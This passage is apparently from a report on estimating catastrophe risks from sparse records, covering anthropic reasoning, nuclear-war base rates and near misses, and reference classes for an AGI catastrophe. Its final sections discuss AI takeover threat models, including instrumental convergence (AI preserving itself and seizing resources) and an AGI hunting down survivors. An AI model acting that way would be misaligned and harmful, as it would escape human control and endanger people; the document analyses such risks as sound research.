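The two rules often give different answers, but neither supports the shadow when there is only one inhabited planet. The example with risks of 50% and 10% shows this if we assume that, when anyone survives, as many people live after the period as before it. Under self-sampling, we weight each possible history by its probability and then pick a random person from it. Under self-indication, we also give more weight to histories with more people. Every history with survivors and a quiet past has the same number of people, so the extra weight makes no difference, and both rules give a 64% probability that the risk is 10%.

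The answer can change if there are many inhabited planets that all share the same unknown risk.

| Situation | Probability that the risk is 10% |
|---|---|
| One planet, either assumption | 64% |
| Many planets, self-indication | 64% |
| Many planets, self-sampling from everyone who ever lives | 59% |
| Many planets, self-sampling only from people alive after the period | 52% |

The last row shows the full anthropic shadow. With enough planets, some people are bound to survive whether the risk is high or low, so the existence of survivors isn't evidence about the risk, as with the centenarians the researcher sought out. But the result also requires a reference class that excludes everyone who lived earlier. It isn't clear how to define such a class outside an invented example: it might consist of observers whose planets are 4.5 billion years old, or of those whose species developed language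 100,000 years ago. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions if the class is large enough for the question. By that standard, a class limited to people at one stage of history looks too narrow.

A separate objection is that reasoning with the shadow is reflectively inconsistent, meaning that people who planned ahead would tell their future selves not to do it. Imagine settlers choosing at random between two valleys. Each year, one valley has a 90% chance of a flood that kills everyone in it, and the other has a 10% chance. After surviving the first year, the settlers can stay or move to the other valley. If their survival were no evidence about which valley they had chosen, they would have no reason to prefer either. But when they first choose a valley, planning to stay gives them a 41% chance of surviving both years, and planning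 to move gives them 9%. Settlers planning in advance would therefore decide to stay, which means treating survival as evidence that they chose the safer valley.

This seems decisive for a single group of people deciding how to stay alive. It is less decisive for many planets with a shared risk, where the best policy depends on the planner's aim. A planner who wants to maximize the total accuracy of all survivors would have those with quiet pasts report 64%, while one who wants to maximize their average accuracy would have them report 52%.

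### Turchin's defence of the shadow

In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) argues that the anthropic shadow is real and that the Earth is therefore more fragile than it appears, but concedes that self-indication limits the effect. If life survives on all 100 planets in one group and on only one of 100 in another, an observer is 100 times as likely to live in the safe group. But dangerous planets may be far more common to begin with. If 10,000 planets each have a 1% chance of survival and only ten are perfectly safe, observers will arise on about 100 dangerous planets and ten safe ones. An observer would then have a 91% chance of living on a dangerous planet that had survived by luck.

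This arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that survivors misread their records. The prior probability that a given planet was dangerous was 99.9%, and survival lowered it to 91%. The observer should worry because dangerous planets are so common, which is a claim about astronomy that belongs in the prior.

Turchin also suggests that no habitable planet is completely safe. Impacts probably created the Moon, may have brought water to the Earth and cleared the way for mammals by killing the dinosaurs, so a planet without them might never produce observers. That would be a good reason to doubt that the Earth is free of danger, but it doesn't show how often large impacts occur.

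Another objection to the shadow is that observers have existed for a long time without dying out, which would be surprising if the danger were great. Turchin replies that only people who can understand the idea of an anthropic shadow should count as observers, and that such people have existed for only about 50 years. This reference class is very narrow, and its recent starting date suits his argument. If Thomas is right, the date when observers appeared makes no difference.

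How much the shadow matters depends on how lucky the Earth has been. Turchin calls the shadow weak if the odds against survival were between ten to one and a few powers of ten more, and strong if they were many powers of ten more. Survival odds of 1 in 10¹⁰ would shorten the Earth's habitable future from about a billion years to 100 million, and 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ would shorten it to about 12 million, which is still plenty of time to settle other planets.

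Turchin is therefore more concerned about "anthropic fragility", in which a catastrophe is long overdue and a small human action could set it off. The main example is runaway global warming. If the shadow is strong, Turchin estimates that about 0.5°C of human-caused warming would be enough to start it, and the world has already warmed by more than that.

That estimate assumes that the climate's tolerance shrinks in proportion to the Earth's remaining lifetime, which the survival formula does not imply. A catastrophe with a constant hazard rate does not become more likely the longer it fails to occur, so fragility also requires some pressure that builds up over time, and physical evidence would have to show that this pressure exists.

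The Earth was also warmer 56 million years ago, when a burst of warming raised temperatures by about 5 to 8°C before they fell again. Turchin discounts this episode partly because nobody would be alive to observe a worse outcome. If survival counts as evidence, the episode is only partly reassuring, because carbon dioxide is rising faster today and the continents have moved.

Turchin also suggests, more speculatively, that intelligence tends to evolve only on planets that are close to their end. Intelligence helps animals cope with a changing environment, so an unstable climate might both produce intelligent species and threaten them. This hypothesis about evolution could be true even if survivors interpreted their past correctly. We know of only one technological species, so there is little evidence either way.

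### Evidence from the date of Earth's formation

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, accept that there is a selection effect and look for evidence that avoids it. They consider cosmic catastrophes that would permanently sterilise a planet. These include some that people have feared a particle collider might trigger, such as a black hole that swallows the Earth.

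For most of these catastrophes, researchers can use objects whose destruction wouldn't have prevented human life. None of the solar system's other planets has collapsed into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see stars more than ten billion years old. An observer on Earth could have found that a planet had collapsed or that no stars that old remained, at least if the destruction of one object doesn't destroy others.

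This method fails for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in which empty space falls into a state of lower energy. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Nobody could see the destruction before it reached them, so seeing none is no evidence against vacuum decay.

Tegmark and Bostrom avoid the problem by using the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because few regions of space would last long enough for observers to evolve on later ones. Suppose vacuum decay sterilises a given region once every billion years on average, and observers take equally long to evolve on every planet. Observers would be about 60 times as likely to appear on a planet that formed five billion years after the Big Bang as on one that formed when the Earth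 did. If the average interval were ten billion years, the ratio would be only 1.5.

They combine these survival chances with a published estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each stage of cosmic history. This shows how surprising the Earth's late formation would be at each rate of catastrophe.

| Average time between catastrophes | Share of observers on planets that formed as late as Earth |
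|---|---|
| 2.5 billion years | 5% |
| 1.6 billion years | 1% |
| 1.1 billion years | 0.1% |

Tegmark and Bostrom conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that sterilising catastrophes happen no more than about once per billion years. They don't need to know how long observers usually take to evolve, because that time cancels out if it is independent of when the planet formed. The planet-formation estimate could be off by about 20%, but that would hardly matter for a limit this low.

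The limit also applies to colliders, provided that the same kinds of collisions occur in nature. An earlier safety report found that natural collisions would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would. The annual risk from colliders is therefore below one in a trillion. This justifies Hut and Rees's conclusion without relying on the Earth having survived.

Thomas thinks this indirect method is unnecessary and discards useful evidence. Counting the full 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay raises the shortest interval plausible at 95% confidence from 2.5 to about 4.5 billion years. Both sides therefore agree that such events are extremely rare.

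However, the method applies only to a narrow range of catastrophes. As Turchin points out, it can't limit the rate of catastrophes peculiar to the Earth, because there is no evidence that life here could have evolved any faster. Tegmark and Bostrom themselves exclude natural disasters that leave a planet habitable, as well as dangers that depend on new technology, such as nuclear war and engineered microbes, so the Earth's age doesn't help us interpret the decades since 1945 without a nuclear war.

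### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument also depends on the observer's position, but it uses birth order instead of a record of catastrophes. About 100 billion humans have been born so far. Suppose the total who will ever live is either 200 billion or 20 trillion, and both seem equally likely at first. Under self-sampling, a person's chance of having any particular place in the order is 100 times as high if the total is 200 billion, so the probability of that total rises from 50% to 99%. Self-indication cancels this increase completely, because it favours the larger total by 100 to 1 before anyone considers birth order.

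The anthropic shadow is therefore different from the doomsday argument. It is the claim that people underestimate how dangerous the past was, while the doomsday argument's conclusion is that they should expect a short future even if they have judged every known danger correctly.

*How to Select Observers* (Garisto, 2020) traces much of the disagreement over the doomsday argument to how the observer is selected. For example, a prison might have one block of two cells and another of six, each numbered from one. A prisoner who learns that their cell is number 2 is equally likely to be in either block, because each block has one such cell. But if a warden picks a block at random, then a prisoner at random from that block, and the prisoner is in cell 2, there is a 75% chance that the block is the small one.

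The doomsday argument requires the second kind of selection, in which only one possible history becomes real and the observer is then drawn from it. Garisto finds a doomsday effect only under assumptions that seem "somewhat unreasonable". The prison example illustrates the disagreement well, but it can't show which kind of selection applies to people.

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, tries to defend the doomsday argument against the self-indication objection by allowing for other civilisations. A universe with more observers might have more civilisations instead of larger ones, and low birth numbers are more common when there are many small civilisations. On this reasoning, if *r* people have been born so far, the probability that the total will exceed *N* is *r*/*N*. Assuming about 140 million births per year, Simpson estimates a 13% chance of extinction by 2100 and a median time remaining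 of about 700 years.

Simpson summarises the risk over this century as 0.2% per year and concludes that the current risk is higher. The formula gives a slightly lower initial risk, 0.14% per year, if there have been exactly 100 billion births so far. Allowing for the paper's threefold uncertainty in that number raises the initial risk to about 0.17%.

The assumptions are a bigger problem than the rounding. The estimate requires each person to be a typical member of a class that includes any observers on other planets. It also assumes that the sizes of civilisations follow a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are enormous, and that the number of births per year stays constant. If births fell by half, the median time remaining would double to about 1,400 years.

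The calculation also uses no information about specific dangers. It would give the same answer if nobody had invented nuclear weapons, as long as the same number of people had been born. Even someone who accepts its assumptions should therefore treat 0.2% as a starting point and adjust it for what is known about particular threats.

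## Eight decades without a nuclear exchange

Nuclear weapons have threatened civilisation for longer than any other technology, and the 81 years since 1945 are a long enough record to try the zero-event formulas on. The formulas require a count of past events, which analysts can defensibly set at either zero or one.

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, define nuclear war as an attack by one state on another with nuclear weapons. By this definition, the only nuclear war was the United States' attack on Japan in August 1945, so the historical rate was one in 72 years when they wrote. They consider this rate a poor guide to the present. Scientists invented nuclear weapons during World War II, which can't happen again, and no other country had any, so American leaders didn't have to fear nuclear retaliation. A record that starts when a country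 at war invents a weapon is also likely to start with the weapon's use.

If the event is instead an exchange, in which nuclear powers attack each other, the count is zero. With *n* = 81, Laplace's rule gives an annual risk of 1/83, or 1.2%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/82, or 0.6%. The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound at 3/81, or 3.7%. Counting 1945 as an event would double the Laplace estimate to 2.4% and triple the Jeffreys estimate to 1.8%. The starting date matters much less. Beginning the record in 1949, when the first Soviet test made an exchange possible, raises the Laplace estimate only to 1.3%.

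The formulas also don't account for how severe the war would be. No nuclear exchange has ever happened, whether small or large enough to kill half of humanity, so Laplace's rule gives the same 1.2% probability to an exchange of any size as to one that kills half of humanity, even though the first includes the second.

### From one year to a century

To estimate the risk over the next *m* years, an analyst needs the whole distribution of possible rates, and the average rate isn't enough. With a uniform prior, *n* quiet years leave each possible annual probability *p* with a weight proportional to (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a given *p*, the chance of *m* more quiet years is (1 − *p*)^*m*. Averaging this over the weights gives

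P(no exchange in *m* years) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

For the next century this is 82/182, or 45%, so the risk of an exchange is 55%.

The estimated annual risk of 1.2% should fall with each year that passes without a nuclear exchange. The chance that the first year is quiet is 82/83. The record would then be 82 years long, so the chance for the second year is 83/84, and so on up to 181/182 for the hundredth. When the hundred fractions are multiplied together, everything cancels except 82/182, which is a 45% chance of a century without an exchange. Compounding the annual 1.2% keeps the estimate fixed, so it gives a survival chance of only (82/83)^100, or 30%, and overstates the risk at 70%.

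A simpler example shows the same error. Suppose the true annual rate is either 0.2% or 2.2%, with equal probability, so the average is 1.2%. The risk over a century is 18% at the lower rate and 89% at the higher one. The average of those two risks is 54%, while compounding the average rate of 1.2% gives 70%.

With the Jeffreys prior, the correct risk for the century is 33%, but compounding the mean annual risk gives 46%. The error is small over ten years. With the uniform prior, the correct ten-year risk is 10.9%, and compounding gives 11.4%.

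All these figures depend on the assumption that the risk is the same every year. Baum and colleagues object that the risk depends on world politics, and note that some experts thought it rose during the Ukraine crisis of 2013 to 2015. If nearly all the risk comes from a few severe crises, the calm years are weak evidence, and the record contains far fewer than 81 real trials.

### Two models that use near misses

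Analysts try to get more information from the record by studying near misses. On 9 November 1979, a technician at NORAD, the North American command that watches for missile attacks, mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational computer, and the simulated attack set off a nuclear alert. On 25 January 1995, Russia's warning system picked up a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile launched from a submarine. Russian leaders considered an immediate nuclear response and decided against it.

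The engineer Martin Hellman used such precursors to estimate the risk from a crisis like the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, divides the path to war into four steps: an event that could start a crisis, the crisis itself, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and escalation to full-scale war. Hellman counted three possible initiating events in 50 years, or 6% per year, and one of the three became a crisis. There was no record for the last two steps, so Hellman allowed each a probability between 10% and 50%:

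0.06 × 0.33 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.0002 to 0.005

The annual risk of full-scale war is therefore 0.02% to 0.5%. Hellman calls this a lower bound on the total risk, because it covers only one way for deterrence to fail. That is right only if the two probabilities he guessed aren't too high. Baum and colleagues add that he should have given ranges for the first two steps too, since there could easily have been one initiating event, or five.

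Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled a different path, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a retaliatory strike. In the American system, a warning from one type of sensor triggers a first conference of officers. A second conference follows if another type of sensor confirms the warning, and if confidence is high, a third is held to brief the president. From 1977 to 1983, false alarms led to 999 first conferences, six second conferences and no third conferences. The Norwegian rocket is the only alarm known to have reached the equivalent of the third stage in either country.

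Barrett and colleagues combined these rates with the chance of a US–Russia crisis, when leaders would be more likely to believe an alarm, and ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The average annual risk of inadvertent war was 2% and the median was 0.9%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. The median fell to 0.3% when they assumed that leaders would launch on a false alarm only during a crisis.

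The top of that range is high partly because little is known about the final step, a leader's decision whether to launch. For the chance of a launch, Barrett and colleagues used the distribution behind Laplace's rule, which has an average of one in three given one alarm on record and no launch. They acknowledge that their method is better at giving a range than a best estimate for such steps.

Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, warn that policymakers may see such a wide range and ignore the risk because so little is known about it. They argue that the high upper end is a reason to pay more attention. Even a rough estimate can be useful. Hellman notes that one failure of deterrence per 100 million years would be acceptable, while at 1% per year a child born today would be more likely than not to experience a nuclear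 war.

### Why a longer list doesn't raise the estimate

*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. *“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) examines 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents, including the one that involved nuclear war.

A simple count doesn't support treating a longer list of near misses as evidence of greater danger. Suppose there have been *k* near misses in 81 years and none led to war. Near misses happen at a rate of *k*/81 per year, and by Laplace's rule the chance that the next one leads to war is 1/(*k* + 2). The annual risk is the product of the two.

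| List | Near misses without war | Implied annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | 13 | 1.07% |
| Tertrais | 49 | 1.19% |
| Baum and colleagues | 59 | 1.19% |

More near misses mean more chances for war, but also more occasions on which war didn't follow. The two effects almost cancel, and as the list grows the estimate approaches 1/81, or 1.2%, about what Laplace's rule gave without counting near misses. Barrett and colleagues observed a similar effect in their model. When they assumed fewer false alarms, the estimated risk fell less than proportionally, because fewer harmless alarms also meant less evidence that a given alarm is unlikely to lead to war.

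Near misses can therefore change the estimate only if analysts can judge how close each one came to war. The table below applies three judgements to the 13 cases that Lewis and colleagues list.

| Chance that each case would lead to war | Expected wars per year | Chance of getting through all 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 1 in 8,192 |
| 10% | 1.6% | 25% |
| 1% | 0.16% | 88% |

The absence of nuclear war is strong evidence against the first row. It favours the third row over the second by only 3.5 to 1, although their annual risks differ tenfold.

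### Gaps and exaggerations in the list

Governments keep many incidents secret. According to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so their model relies on data that were already three decades old. Baum and colleagues expect their list to include a larger share of American incidents than of other countries' incidents, because the United States is relatively open and historians have studied it well. Lewis and colleagues found little public information about China or North Korea and warn against taking this lack of information as a sign of safety.

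Secrecy also makes recent years look safer, much as delays in declaring species extinct make recent losses look smaller. The list by Lewis and colleagues ends in 2002, perhaps because safeguards improved or because records of later incidents are still classified. Declassification is unlikely to reveal incidents evenly, because officials choose what to release and may withhold the most embarrassing records.

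Other errors make the list too long or too dramatic. In 1952 President Truman claimed to have forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum involving a nuclear threat, but Baum and colleagues cite research that found no evidence of one. They also describe reports that a Soviet submarine carried nuclear weapons during the 1971 India-Pakistan war. These reports seem to have come from confusion over the term "nuclear submarine", which can simply mean a nuclear-powered one.

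Even a famous incident can be hard to judge. During the Cuban missile crisis, American sailors dropped depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it had a nuclear torpedo. In one account, published in 2002, the commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In a 2007 account, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky, but the submarine was never close to firing. An analyst might put the chance of a launch at 50% based on the first account and 1% based on the second.

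### Fragility or working safeguards

Tertrais concludes that the people in charge of nuclear weapons have been careful, with rare exceptions, and that no incident came very close to nuclear use. Lewis and colleagues conclude from many of the same events that the world has been lucky, because individuals sometimes prevented disaster by disobeying instructions.

An accident in 1961 fits both readings. An American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two nuclear bombs completed three of its four arming steps. Optimists can point out that the last safeguard worked. If each of four safeguards had an independent 10% chance of failing, there would be, on average, 36 accidents with exactly three failures for every accident with four. But the safeguards weren't independent here, because the plane's break-up set off the arming process. When one cause can defeat several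 safeguards, a near miss suggests a much higher risk of detonation.

False alarms in calm periods support the optimists. In Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019), Luisa Rodriguez notes that many of them ended when officers found no other evidence of an attack and concluded that the equipment was faulty. The system is supposed to work this way, and it stopped 993 of the 999 alarms from 1977 to 1983 at the first stage. Rodriguez rightly calls this very weak evidence about the overall risk. Those seven years included no crisis like that of 1962, and in a severe crisis, according to Barrett and colleagues, a single type of sensor may be enough for a high-confidence warning.

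It would help to separate incidents that planned safeguards stopped from those that ended well for other reasons. CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble* reports that a European research project has developed a way to identify cases in which a technical failure or a breach of protocol prevented a catastrophe. Such cases should count as evidence of fragility, because nobody can rely on another failure or breach to have the same effect.

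### Would a nuclear war have left anyone to notice?

Baum and colleagues also suggest that the historical record may understate the risk of nuclear war because of the anthropic shadow. Critics reject anthropic shadow arguments in general, but even supporters should expect a small effect here, because most nuclear wars would probably leave many survivors. In a 2008 expert survey that Rodriguez cites, the annual risk of nuclear war was about 0.39% for a war that kills at least a million people, 0.12% for one that kills at least a billion, and 0.011% for one that causes human extinction. By those figures, about one in 35 nuclear wars that kill at least a million people would cause extinction.

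According to the nuclear fine-tuning argument, the bias is still large. The argument is based on a debate about God, in which some philosophers argue that the laws of physics seem so well suited to life that somebody must have designed them. Others reply that if there are many universes, some will permit life by chance, and observers can exist only in those. In the nuclear version, the coincidence is that every close call ended well. Four close calls, each with a 50% chance of disaster, would all end well only 6% of the time. But if there are many versions of Earth, some will get through every close call by luck, and most people will live on those, because nuclear war greatly reduces the population of the others.

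Suppose 95% of these Earths have had a nuclear war that killed 95% of their people. About 51% of the people now alive would still live on an Earth without one. Defenders conclude that our history without a nuclear war is unsurprising even if the risk was very high, and therefore gives little reason to trust deterrence or safety measures.

The arithmetic is correct, but a low risk still explains the record better. If only 5% of Earths had such a war, 99.7% of people would live on an Earth without one. The table shows how strongly a history without such a war favours a total risk of 5% over 95%.

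| Method | Odds in favour of the lower risk |
|---|---|
| Treating survival as evidence | 19 to 1 |
| Sampling people alive now, if war kills 30% | 14 to 1 |
| Sampling people alive now, if war kills 95% | 2 to 1 |

The selection effect is therefore large only if there are many Earths, if people should reason as random members of the population now alive, and if a nuclear war would kill nearly everyone. The argument also depends on the close calls having been very dangerous, which Tertrais disputes.

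Smaller nuclear disasters provide a test that is almost free of this bias, because most people would have survived to record them. If luck alone had prevented a global war, we might expect a few cases since 1945 in which a bomb went off by accident or a state used one in a regional war, but there have been none. The test would fail if any such detonation would have led to a global war, but that seems too strong a claim. An accident like Goldsboro would have destroyed one area, and officials might have worked out that the bomb was their own.

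### What experts and forecasters expect

Rodriguez averaged historical rates, surveys and forecasts to estimate the risk of nuclear war at 1.1% per year, and of a US–Russia nuclear war at 0.38%. The first figure is close to Laplace's, but this is partly a coincidence. It matches the average of four estimates: 1.4% from the 1945 attack, 0.39% from a survey, 0.40% from a forecast, and 2.2% from a 2005 survey about any nuclear attack. Barrett and colleagues report that 79% of respondents to the 2005 survey expected terrorists to carry out the attack, so the 2.2% mostly concerns terrorism rather than war. Without it, the average is 0.7%.

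The US–Russia figure matches the average of 0.9%, 0.24% and 0.01%. The first is Barrett and colleagues' median, which covers only inadvertent war. The geometric mean of the three numbers, which gives less weight to the highest, is 0.13%, about a third of the average.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts so far. Respondents estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer was 5% among 110 experts and 1% among 41 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Members of the public gave 10%. The table compares these results with earlier surveys listed in the paper.

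| Survey | Event | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, 11 nuclear experts | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005, 79 security experts | Any nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022, 12 nuclear experts | Loss of at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 2024, 110 nuclear experts | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| 2024, 41 superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

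For the 21 years from 2024 to 2045, the formula gives a 21% risk of an exchange with a uniform prior and 11% with the Jeffreys prior. The experts' 5% could be consistent with either figure if most exchanges would kill fewer than 10 million people. The experts may also have information that a count of quiet years leaves out, since those who gave low estimates often cited the continued success of deterrence. The superforecasters' good record only modestly supports their lower figure because, as Williams and colleagues note, most evidence of such skill comes from forecasts one to six months ahead.

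Estimates for a particular crisis vary much more. During the war in Ukraine, according to Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, commentators put the chance of nuclear war at between 10% and 25%, and some may have exaggerated it to press governments to act. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the danger to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years before the war and once a year during it. With a six-chamber gun, that means an annual risk of 1.1% before the war and 17% during it. Even at 17% a year, the chance of four years without disaster is 48%, so a few such years can't show that the estimate was wrong.

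The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes an even wider disagreement. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear strike on London within the next month. The highest estimate, 0.02%, was four million times the lowest, 0.000000005%. No strike occurred that month, as was almost certain whichever forecaster was right.

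## Reference classes for an AI catastrophe

Superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) would outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. It has no historical record, unlike nuclear weapons, which have an 81-year one, so a base rate for an AGI catastrophe has to come from other kinds of event. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected dozens of candidates and sorted them into six reference classes. Depending on how an analyst combines the classes, the prior probability of human extinction through AGI by 2070 ranges from 0.01% to about 17%, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%.

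The table gives the results for a fifty-year period.

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff counts | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known extinction threats | Calculated chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier inventions | Chance of extinction per threatening invention | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
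| Existing AI systems | Chance of an incident that kills eight billion people | 0 to 0.52% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Defective products | Share of products with a serious defect | 0.00000002% to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.06% |
| States and companies | Share of resources they control | 4.7% to 50% | 20% | 29% |

The geometric mean, normally the lower of the two averages, is higher in two rows because Freitas-Groff averages odds instead of probabilities and replaces zeros with the next-lowest estimate.

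Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and encourages readers to adjust the results. The exercise dates from 2023, so its figures for existing AI systems apply to much weaker systems than today's. The label "by 2070" is also imprecise, because for most of the classes the fifty years begin when somebody builds a superhuman AGI. If that happens in 2040, the period runs until 2090.

### Newly dominant species

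People who worry about AGI often compare humanity's position with that of animals when humans arrived. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Freitas-Groff gives this reference class the most weight because most arguments for AI risk are about intelligence in general. One example is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with almost any goal will try to preserve themselves and acquire resources. If the thesis holds for machines, it should also hold for clever animals, so their history can be used to test it.

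Humans killed off other species largely by hunting them, spreading disease and taking over their habitats, and an AGI might do none of these things. Freitas-Groff replies that in each case humans were expanding without regard for other species, and an AGI could do the same. This makes the comparison relevant, but it doesn't show that the proportion of victims would be similar.

The highest estimates come from the megafauna, the large land animals that disappeared as humans spread around the world. About 50% of their species and 67% of their genera died out. Freitas-Groff also divides these figures by the number of living great ape or primate species, since no other ape or primate seems to have wiped out another species. The 50% becomes 6.25% when divided by the eight species of great ape and 0.11% when divided by the 450 species of primate. Ten of the 17 estimates in the class are figures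 for humans divided in this way.

Dividing by 450 gives the damage done by a typical primate, which is the right figure only if AGI's advantage over people would resemble that primate's advantage over the species around it. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has noted, chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. A system that outperformed people at nearly everything seems closer to humans than to a typical primate, although humans are then the only example to estimate from.

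### How the choice of extinctions changes the prior

Even if humans are the only relevant species, the estimate depends on which of their victims an analyst counts.

| Victims | Period | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Megafauna genera | About 36,000 years | 67% |
| Megafauna species | About 36,000 years | 50% |
| Mammal species, projected from their current status | Next 100 years | 15.9% |
| Bird genera | Since 1500 | 1.6% |
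| Mammal species | Since 1500 | 1.4% |
| Ray-finned fish genera | Since 1500 | 0.08% |

The highest share is more than 800 times the lowest. The projection for mammals is 11 times the loss biologists have recorded since 1500, so an analyst who uses it is relying on a forecast.

The denominator is unclear here too. The AI researcher Steinhardt writes in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* that about 34% of all mammals died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, but Freitas-Groff gives almost the same figure for large and medium-sized mammals only. The narrower description is more plausible, because only 11% of all mammal genera have disappeared in the past 130,000 years. Taking 34% as the risk to a typical mammal would overstate it severalfold.

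The dispute over whether to measure extinctions by the share lost or by the rate of loss has an even larger effect. If half of the megafauna species died out over 36,000 years at a constant hazard rate, then exp(−36,000μ) = 0.5, which gives about 19 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). The rate for mammals since 1500 is about 29 E/MSY. The megafauna lost a share of species 35 times as large, but the more recent mammals died out faster. Over fifty years, these rates give a species a risk of only 0.10% and 0.14%, compared with the 50% that comes from using the share of megafauna lost. (The megafauna rate is a worldwide average, and losses in any one region may have been much faster.)

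Freitas-Groff handles this problem by considering two timescales, one biological and one computational. If an AGI acts as slowly as a newly evolved species, the estimates based on humans fall to zero over fifty years. If it instead causes extinctions in proportion to the calculations it performs, the full 50% or 67% applies, because Freitas-Groff assumes that within fifty years an AGI would perform as many calculations as human brains did up to the megafauna extinctions.

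Nearly all of the 6.69% average therefore comes from the computational clock, which is an assumption about AI that no extinction record can confirm. An AGI might do thousands of years' worth of human thinking in a week and still have to wait for factories to be built. Freitas-Groff partly concedes this by giving the slower clock some weight.

### Which victims resemble humanity

Humans are large and reproduce slowly, like the megafauna, but they are also numerous and widespread and eat a varied diet, like rats and other survivors. Unlike mammoths, humans can also recognise a threat and organise against it.

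Comparing causes is more useful than comparing traits. Steinhardt explains that most predators don't wipe out their prey, because prey evolve defences and predators starve when prey become scarce. A predator threatens a whole species when the prey haven't had time to adapt and the predator can live on something else. Human hunters in Australia and the Americas met both conditions, since the animals there had never encountered humans and the hunters could eat plants or other animals when one kind of prey ran out.

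People would have had little time to adapt to a superhuman AGI, but it is less clear whether the AGI could manage without them. AI systems currently need people to make their chips and run their power stations, so a system that killed everyone would soon lose its supply of chips and power. People would lose that protection if machines could do this work. The extinction of the megafauna is therefore a better guide to a self-sufficient AGI than to one that still depends on human labour.

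How suddenly humans arrived also seems to matter. Freitas-Groff reports that 62 to 80% of megafauna died out in Australia and the Americas, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11 to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals and humans had evolved side by side. He puts the ratio at four to six, but the ranges allow anything from 2.4 to 7.3. The researchers Steinhardt relies on attribute most of the Eurasian losses to climate change. If they are right, the losses caused by humans differed even more between the two groups of continents, but the worldwide figure of 50% overstates the losses humans caused.

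Fish are also a poor match, because humans don't live in the sea and have no use for most of it, which leaves many fish with somewhere to live. The 0.08% figure might suit an AGI that had little use for the places where people live. For an AGI that wanted the same land and energy as people, a land animal is the better comparison. People may also be able to choose what an AGI wants, because they would design it, and no animal designed the species that displaced it.

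### Threats with a calculated risk

AGI is also one of many things that people have argued could cause human extinction. For this class, Freitas-Groff collected threats whose probability somebody had calculated from data or physical evidence, such as asteroids more than 10 km across, exploding stars and biological attacks. The top of the range is a 1 in 89,000 annual chance that bioterrorism kills eight billion people, an estimate that comes from extending a curve fitted to smaller attacks. This gives a probability of 0.056% over fifty years.

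The argument for using this reference class is that killing every human is difficult whatever the cause, so the frequency of extinction from other threats gives a rough idea of the risk from AGI. Freitas-Groff expects the resulting estimate to be too low, because a system with goals, unlike an accident, might pursue the last survivors. The estimate could also be too high, because the evidence for the other threats is stronger than the evidence for the threat from AGI.

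The selection of threats pushes the estimate down. Freitas-Groff left out subjective estimates, which tend to be high, including Ord's figures for human-made dangers. The list's figure for nuclear war, which covers both extinction and a collapse of civilisation without recovery, is 1 in 2 million per year. The 2008 expert survey's figure for extinction alone was about 0.011% per year, or 220 times as high. A class limited to risks that somebody could calculate may therefore reflect which risks are easy to calculate more than how dangerous a new technology is.

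### Earlier inventions

An analyst can instead compare AGI with earlier inventions that might have seemed capable of ending humanity. None of them did, so this record also contains zero events. Freitas-Groff counts the inventions in three ways and applies the Jeffreys prior to each count. The table shows the counts implied by the resulting estimates, and the last column gives the results of Laplace's rule for the same counts.

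| How Freitas-Groff counts threatening inventions | Implied number | Jeffreys estimate | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | About 81 | 0.61% | 1.2% |
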